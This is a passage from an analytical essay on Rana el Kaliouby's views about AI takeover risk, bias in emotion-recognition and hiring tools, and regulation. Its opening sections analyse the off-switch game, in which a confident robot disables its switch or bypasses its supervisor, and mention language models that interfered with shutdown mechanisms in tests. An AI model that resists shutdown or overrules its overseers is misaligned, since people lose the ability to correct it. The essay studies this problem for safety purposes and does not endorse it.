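That gain disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 10. Any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worth less, so the robot does better to disable the switch. The gain also disappears if the person judges badly. Someone who decides by tossing a coin lets the action through half the time, so waiting is worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

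The rate of human error at which waiting stops being the robot's best choice also depends on how uncertain the robot is. The table below keeps the same payoffs but varies the probability the robot assigns to the action being good. The last column gives that error rate, assuming the person is equally likely to err in either direction.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
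|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, a robot with an unreliable supervisor turns itself off, which is safe. In the other rows, it goes ahead without permission. At 99% confidence, it would bypass a supervisor who is wrong only one time in thirty, even though its only goal is to benefit that person.

It is sometimes right for a machine to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. This is a problem for el Kaliouby because an AI far more intelligent than people might have similar grounds for discounting their judgement. Her switch is least dependable with very capable and confident machines, which people would most need to stop.

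The original paper assumed simple mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever form those beliefs and mistakes take.

A robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, so developers cannot solve the problem by making machines as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company selling AI agents that do many kinds of work therefore has a commercial reason to make them confident.

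The game's assumptions also favor an optimistic conclusion. The robot is trying to help the person from the start, makes only one decision, and can learn what the person wants only by waiting. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. In tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although the settings were artificial.

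People may well be able to keep a working off switch, but only if developers design for it. In her reply to Ford, el Kaliouby treated the switch as something people already have.

### Does talk of extinction distract from bias?

El Kaliouby had good reason in 2018 to call bias a more imminent concern than an AI takeover, since biased systems were already in use. But if AI replaces human researchers in 2027, the two problems are no longer far apart in time.

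Critics of takeover fears often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. El Kaliouby didn't quite say this to Ford, but it would strengthen her case if it were true. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They presented AI's risks to participants in different ways, then measured their concerns. People who had seen apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi says the public debate should not be "either-or".

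The results support el Kaliouby's ranking, because participants consistently worried more about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe. They also remove one reason for keeping quiet about catastrophe. One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion goes too far, because the experiments did not test whether work on extinction takes time or money that would otherwise go to work on bias. A survey respondent can worry about one problem without worrying less about the other, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget.

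### What changed by 2026

Reid Hoffman, rather than el Kaliouby, argued against existential risk when the two talked in 2024 to launch her podcast. In the Masters of Scale recording, he says that the real dangers come from AI in the hands of bad actors, such as criminals, terrorists and rogue states. He would keep a short, fixed list of things to prevent before any launch and deal with the rest through constant improvement. Hoffman led the first commercial investment round in OpenAI, so he had a stake in launching.

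El Kaliouby neither endorsed nor disputed his view of existential risk. She said she heard him calling for developers to think ahead about what could go wrong, without letting that stop innovation. Bad actors are certainly a danger, but that is no reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, since a developer can face both problems with the same system.

At South by Southwest in March 2026, she still rejected the idea of a takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films, but she accepted that AI would be smarter than people, a prospect she had treated as remote in 2018. In the Masters of Scale recording, Safian played a clip of the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington saying that people will never be more intelligent than AI and should aim to be wiser. El Kaliouby agreed, and said that people should let AI be smarter and rely more on intuition and on signals from the body, such as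 goosebumps or a gut feeling.

This is a large concession, because in 2018 she could say that machines were nowhere near human ability. Once they surpass it, people need another way to stay in charge, and it is uncertain whether wisdom is enough. In the off-switch game, a person is useful as a supervisor only if they can tell good actions from bad ones, and a gut feeling is a poor guide to a plan that nobody understands. Rejecting *Terminator* doesn't help much either, since the robot in the game has no goal of harming anyone. Safian closed the session by saying that it is not too late "to take agency over what we build", which sounds like el Kaliouby's argument from 2018.

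She went further that spring, when she moderated a discussion between Tegmark and the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the MIT Media Lab. Introducing the recording for her podcast, she said she had been thinking a lot about how people can ensure that AI is safe when it may soon be more intelligent than humans for the first time. That question is hard to reconcile with being unconcerned, though the answers came from her guests.

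Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. He said that when people talk about what could go wrong, those outside MIT sometimes call it doomerism, but at MIT "we call it safety engineering". He has never had a nightmare about the nuclear reactor on MIT's campus, because its designers worked through the possible failures and prevented them. NASA did the same before it sent astronauts to the Moon. This answers el Kaliouby's old complaint about agency well, since people who look for failures in advance are using their agency.

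His examples also show why AI may be harder. Reactor designers understood the physics of what they were building, while developers often don't know what a neural network has learned, as el Kaliouby herself told Ford. NASA's caution owed much to a fire that killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could apply the lesson after a permanent loss of control.

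Tegmark and Esvelt disagreed about how much to entrust to AI. Esvelt wants it to serve as a safeguard. He thinks some dangers will come from combinations of fields that no single expert understands, so people may need a model that can recognise a new threat and refuse to continue. Tegmark objects to handing control to a "weird alien nanny" and hoping it will be nice. The off-switch game helps explain the difficulty, because Esvelt's model would protect people by overruling them when it was more certain than they were, which would also make it hard to correct if it were mistaken.

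El Kaliouby pointed out that the two men differed, but she did not take a side. Esvelt asked the audience whether they would send a child to a camp with a 1% risk of death, and if not, why they would accept that risk for society. El Kaliouby then moved on to her last question. In closing, she said that AI safety needs collaboration across disciplines, and that both guests, like her, believe human flourishing is possible with AI. She did not say how likely she thinks a takeover is, or whether she still holds the view she gave Ford.

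She has also kept up her older interests. Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026), released on December 3, is about AI and dating. El Kaliouby had kept a spreadsheet of notes on the men she met through apps, with entries such as "Shirt not ironed; no chemistry", but had decided to give it up in the hope of a little more serendipity.

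## The present harms she puts first and the safeguards she proposes

El Kaliouby has said much more about the harms AI already causes than about an AI takeover. Her main concern in 2018 was bias, and she told Ford she feared that developers were "rebuilding all the biases that exist in society". Bias still worried her in March 2024, when she called it "one of the biggest concerns around AI" in *From helping people on the autism spectrum to improving driver safety*, an interview with Nanos (2024). She also worried then that AI would take people away from one another, but she listed "a friend, or a therapist" among the good things a personal assistant could be.

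By late 2025, when she spoke to Kirsner, relationships had become her top concern. When Aral asked her in April 2026 what scared her most, she named AI's effect on the fabric of society, relationships and mental health, according to the Masters of Scale recording. Overall, she was "more hopeful than worried".

She has not explained the change, but the technology probably accounts for much of it. The AI that worried people in 2018 mostly screened them for jobs or loans, and few of them ever talked to it. Since then, people have begun to confide in chatbots. The newer harm is also harder to test for. A developer can check before release whether software recognises women's smiles as accurately as men's, but damage to friendships may take years to appear. The longest trials of chatbots and loneliness described above ran for only a few weeks.

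### Missing faces

Much of what el Kaliouby says about bias comes from Affectiva's mistakes. She described one in *Can AI Have Emotional Intelligence?*, a 2021 interview with Kirkland. The company employed a team in Cairo to label images used to train its software. Many of the team wore hijabs, and they pointed out that the training data did not reflect people who looked like them. Affectiva added new data and retrained its models.

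According to Hendrick (2020), in *How to Humanize Technology and Mitigate Bias in AI*, a luxury carmaker once sent Affectiva test data in which everyone had blond hair and blue eyes. Affectiva returned it and reminded the carmaker that its drivers did not all look like that. Software that misses signs of impairment in some drivers protects them less than it protects others. Affectiva also tied bonuses to work on reducing bias, which gave its staff a reason to find such gaps before a customer did.

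In Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an episode of her podcast, el Kaliouby describes a flaw in Affectiva's software that a large client noticed before the company did. The client complained that the software was detecting no smiles among its Chinese users. Affectiva had too few Chinese faces in its data and had tested everyone as a single group. An average can easily hide this kind of failure. If software is right 95% of the time for 90% of the people in a test and 20% of the time for the rest, its overall score is still 87.5%.

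El Kaliouby concludes that AI needs more diverse builders. Affectiva's parent company, Smart Eye, gives similar advice and says it divides its labelling team evenly between men and women. The Cairo story supports this advice. El Kaliouby's guest, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, agreed but thought diverse teams were not enough. Buolamwini, who is Black, once built a digital mirror that could not detect her face until she put on a white plastic mask. The flaw was in the face-tracking code, which she had taken from a public library, as programmers usually do. A diverse team can make the same mistake if it never checks the parts it borrows.

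Buolamwini then tested commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They all did worst on women with darker skin. IBM responded almost at once and had a new model ready by the time she presented her results. Soon afterwards, she recalled, a news report described IBM's work with the New York police on tools for searching surveillance video by hair colour and facial hair. El Kaliouby's usual remedy, more representative data, would make such a tool work on more people, but it could not make a harmful use acceptable.

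### Ranking job candidates

Hiring was el Kaliouby's best example of AI that reduces bias. When Ford suggested in 2018 that an algorithm might be easier to correct than a prejudiced person, she agreed and cited HireVue, which used Affectiva's technology to screen job applicants. Candidates recorded a video interview, and the software ranked them on their answers and non-verbal behaviour. She said the algorithm was blind to gender and ethnicity. She also quoted a case study that HireVue published with Unilever, in which hiring took 90% less time and the diversity of new recruits rose by 16%.

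Software that analyses faces may not be "blind", because it may still detect a candidate's gender from the video when the developer withholds that information. The 16% rise in the Unilever figures could mean that a group's share of recruits went from 25% to 29%, or from 25% to 41%. HireVue had an interest in a good result. It also replaced the résumé and scored candidates' answers, so the figures cannot show what facial analysis contributed.

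In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against HireVue. The company claimed to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence", and EPIC (2021) called its tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021.

SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported the company's explanation that software had become so much better at analysing language that the visual part "no longer significantly added value". HireVue's chief executive said the value it still added was not worth the public concern it caused, and Fortune (2021) also lists criticism as a reason. HireVue did not concede that its assessments had been biased. It released an outside audit that found they worked as advertised on fairness, but the auditors had examined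 only one typical use, not all of the company's algorithms. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of success at work.

HireVue's explanation is a problem both for el Kaliouby's hiring example and for the claim that words carry only 7% of what people communicate. Its chief data scientist said that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. Smiling went with good performance in some customer-facing jobs, but the software usually did not need the face. Predicting job performance is a narrower task than understanding how someone feels. Even so, if the 7% figure were right, a company that had hosted 19 million video interviews should have lost a great deal by ignoring faces.

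The case also tests Affectiva's rule on consent. Its founders had agreed around Picard's kitchen table to accept only uses in which people explicitly opted in and, ideally, got something in return. Affectiva turned away surveillance for lack of consent but accepted hiring, where consent was weak. Job applicants can refuse a video interview, but may lose the job if they do. EPIC's *In re HireVue* argues that they could not consent to the use of their data at all, because the algorithms were secret.

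### The "boys club"

At South by Southwest, el Kaliouby said that AI really is a "boys club". She gets a daily digest of funding news and had noticed that the photographs usually showed two or three men. She argued that AI is creating a great deal of wealth, and that if women don't found or invest in AI companies, the economic gap between women and men will be much wider in five or ten years. In the Masters of Scale recording, she says that women run three of the four companies Blue Tulip has backed. She told Aral that she also wants women among the fund's investors, but that she has to back winning companies whoever leads them.

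American start-ups with at least one female founder raised a record $73.6 billion in 2025, more than a quarter of all US venture funding, according to *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion* (Lazarus, 2026). This total does not clearly contradict her, because more than $30 billion of it went to two companies, Anthropic and Scale AI. All the others together raised about $43 billion, less than the whole group had raised two years earlier. The number of deals fell for the fourth year in a row. Companies founded only by women, which had received about 2% of venture funding in 2022, saw steeper falls in both money and deals than mixed teams did.

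A company counts toward the record if one of its founders is a woman, however many men founded it with her. The total therefore shows little about who owns the shares, the subject of el Kaliouby's warning. Lazarus also reports that men make up 82% of the decision-makers at venture firms with at least $50 million under management, so they probably stand to collect most of the investors' gains too. *Can AI level the playing field for early-stage female founders?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports one hopeful sign. Female founders had long been less optimistic than male founders about raising money, and that gap has now closed for the first time, perhaps because of AI, though it is unclear whether women will actually raise more.

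El Kaliouby also thinks all-male teams build worse products. Her example is the leading humanoid robots, which can fold laundry but look so frightening that she would not have one at home. She contrasts them with a warmer robot from a company founded by a young woman, Grace Brown. She told Aral that she wondered whether the other teams were diverse, so her example rests on a guess about a handful of companies. Her labellers in Cairo are better evidence, because their identities led directly to a change in the data.

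### Restraint by companies and investors

El Kaliouby expects companies to turn down harmful work, as Affectiva did with the security agency's money in 2011. Governments also wanted the technology for lie detection, and political campaigns were another possible market. She told Aral that Affectiva refused them all, giving up millions of dollars, because without guardrails or regulation, bad actors could too easily misuse the data.

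In 2018, Ford asked her about competitors who might sell similar software to an authoritarian state, or to an employer who wanted to spy on staff. She replied that she was a "big advocate of regulation", and did not claim that Affectiva's example would stop them. A refusal to sell can still matter while few companies can do the work, because the buyer has to wait or accept something worse, but it matters less with each new supplier. A refusal also depends on who runs the company, and Affectiva's founders sold it in 2021.

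As an investor, el Kaliouby asks founders about bias, unintended consequences and where people should not use the product. At South by Southwest she said she does not invest in founders who haven't thought about these issues and aren't open to doing so.

These questions probably do the most good while a founder can still change the design cheaply. They can't stop a careless company from raising money elsewhere, and good answers given before an investment aren't binding afterward. They also leave room for judgement about what counts as responsible, as with Synthpop's undisclosed voice agent.

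### Customers and safety tests

At South by Southwest she also told the audience to ask how companies handle bias, security and privacy, because people "vote with [their] feet" when they choose which company gets their $20 a month. This could work for some harms. For example, a parent who learns that a chatbot flatters teenagers can cancel the subscription.

In many cases, though, the person harmed is not the customer. Employers bought HireVue's software, so the candidates it ranked had no subscription to cancel. El Kaliouby opened her episode with Buolamwini by telling the story of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Three years later, the same department wrongly accused Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, of a carjacking after another false match.

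Customers also can't see how a company trained its model or what data it left out. El Kaliouby recognises this and wants more transparency about how developers build and validate models and where people use them. But companies have little reason to voluntarily publish information they would rather hide.

Much like Tegmark, she also wants developers to test every model against safety benchmarks before releasing it, and she wants anyone who deploys a model to do the same. She was responding to reports of young people who had harmed themselves after using chatbots. Safian asked whether a shop such as Walmart would prepare its shopping bot for a customer who started talking about their emotions. El Kaliouby said that such bots need guardrails and well-defined roles, and she mentioned a friend who is developing safety guidelines of this kind. She would also like benchmarks for AI's effect on the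 environment.

A shared test would let customers compare products without knowing how they work inside, but its value depends on who writes it. When Buolamwini examined a leading benchmark for face analysis, she found that more than 70% of the faces were male and about 80% had lighter skin, so a system could score well and still fail most of the world's women. Unless somebody has the power to stop a release, a company whose model fails can release it anyway.

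### An FDA for AI

In 2018 el Kaliouby wanted governments to have that kind of power. She told Ford that she was working through the Partnership on AI, a consortium that Affectiva had joined, on guidelines for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration's approval process. The FDA generally requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before the company can sell it. Under a similar rule, HireVue would have had to prove that facial expressions predicted job performance before it ranked anyone by them. Instead, EPIC complained about a product already in use, and HireVue decided for itself when to withdraw the feature.

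A drug has a stated purpose, however, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. Stoica (2026) argues that regulation should follow what an AI system does in practice, because that matters more than what it is capable of or what its developers imagine it could do. This is a fair objection to relying on tests alone, but regulators who only watch what happens after release will learn of a problem only once it has harmed someone. Drug regulators use tests and also collect reports of side effects. The AI equivalent is weaker and relies on voluntary reports from companies. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says these "have proven insufficient", and LawAI quotes him calling for mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents.

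El Kaliouby herself put less weight on law in 2026. At South by Southwest and in her interview with Aral, she stressed benchmarks, transparency and people's choices. She mentioned the lack of regulation to Aral mainly to explain why Affectiva had needed to refuse work.

The European Union's AI Act restricts her own field, emotion recognition. It bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. Lawmakers' main reasons were that the technology is unreliable and that employees and students have too little power to refuse it. In most other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk but does not forbid it.

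The ban binds every supplier in the European market, which Affectiva's refusals could not do. It also goes further than el Kaliouby did in 2018, when she thought it would be "super-interesting" if employees could opt in anonymously and let their employer see an overall score for stress or engagement. That would probably be illegal in Europe if the software read their faces, because the Act makes no exception for consent. Affectiva's work on drowsy drivers is less likely to be illegal, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.
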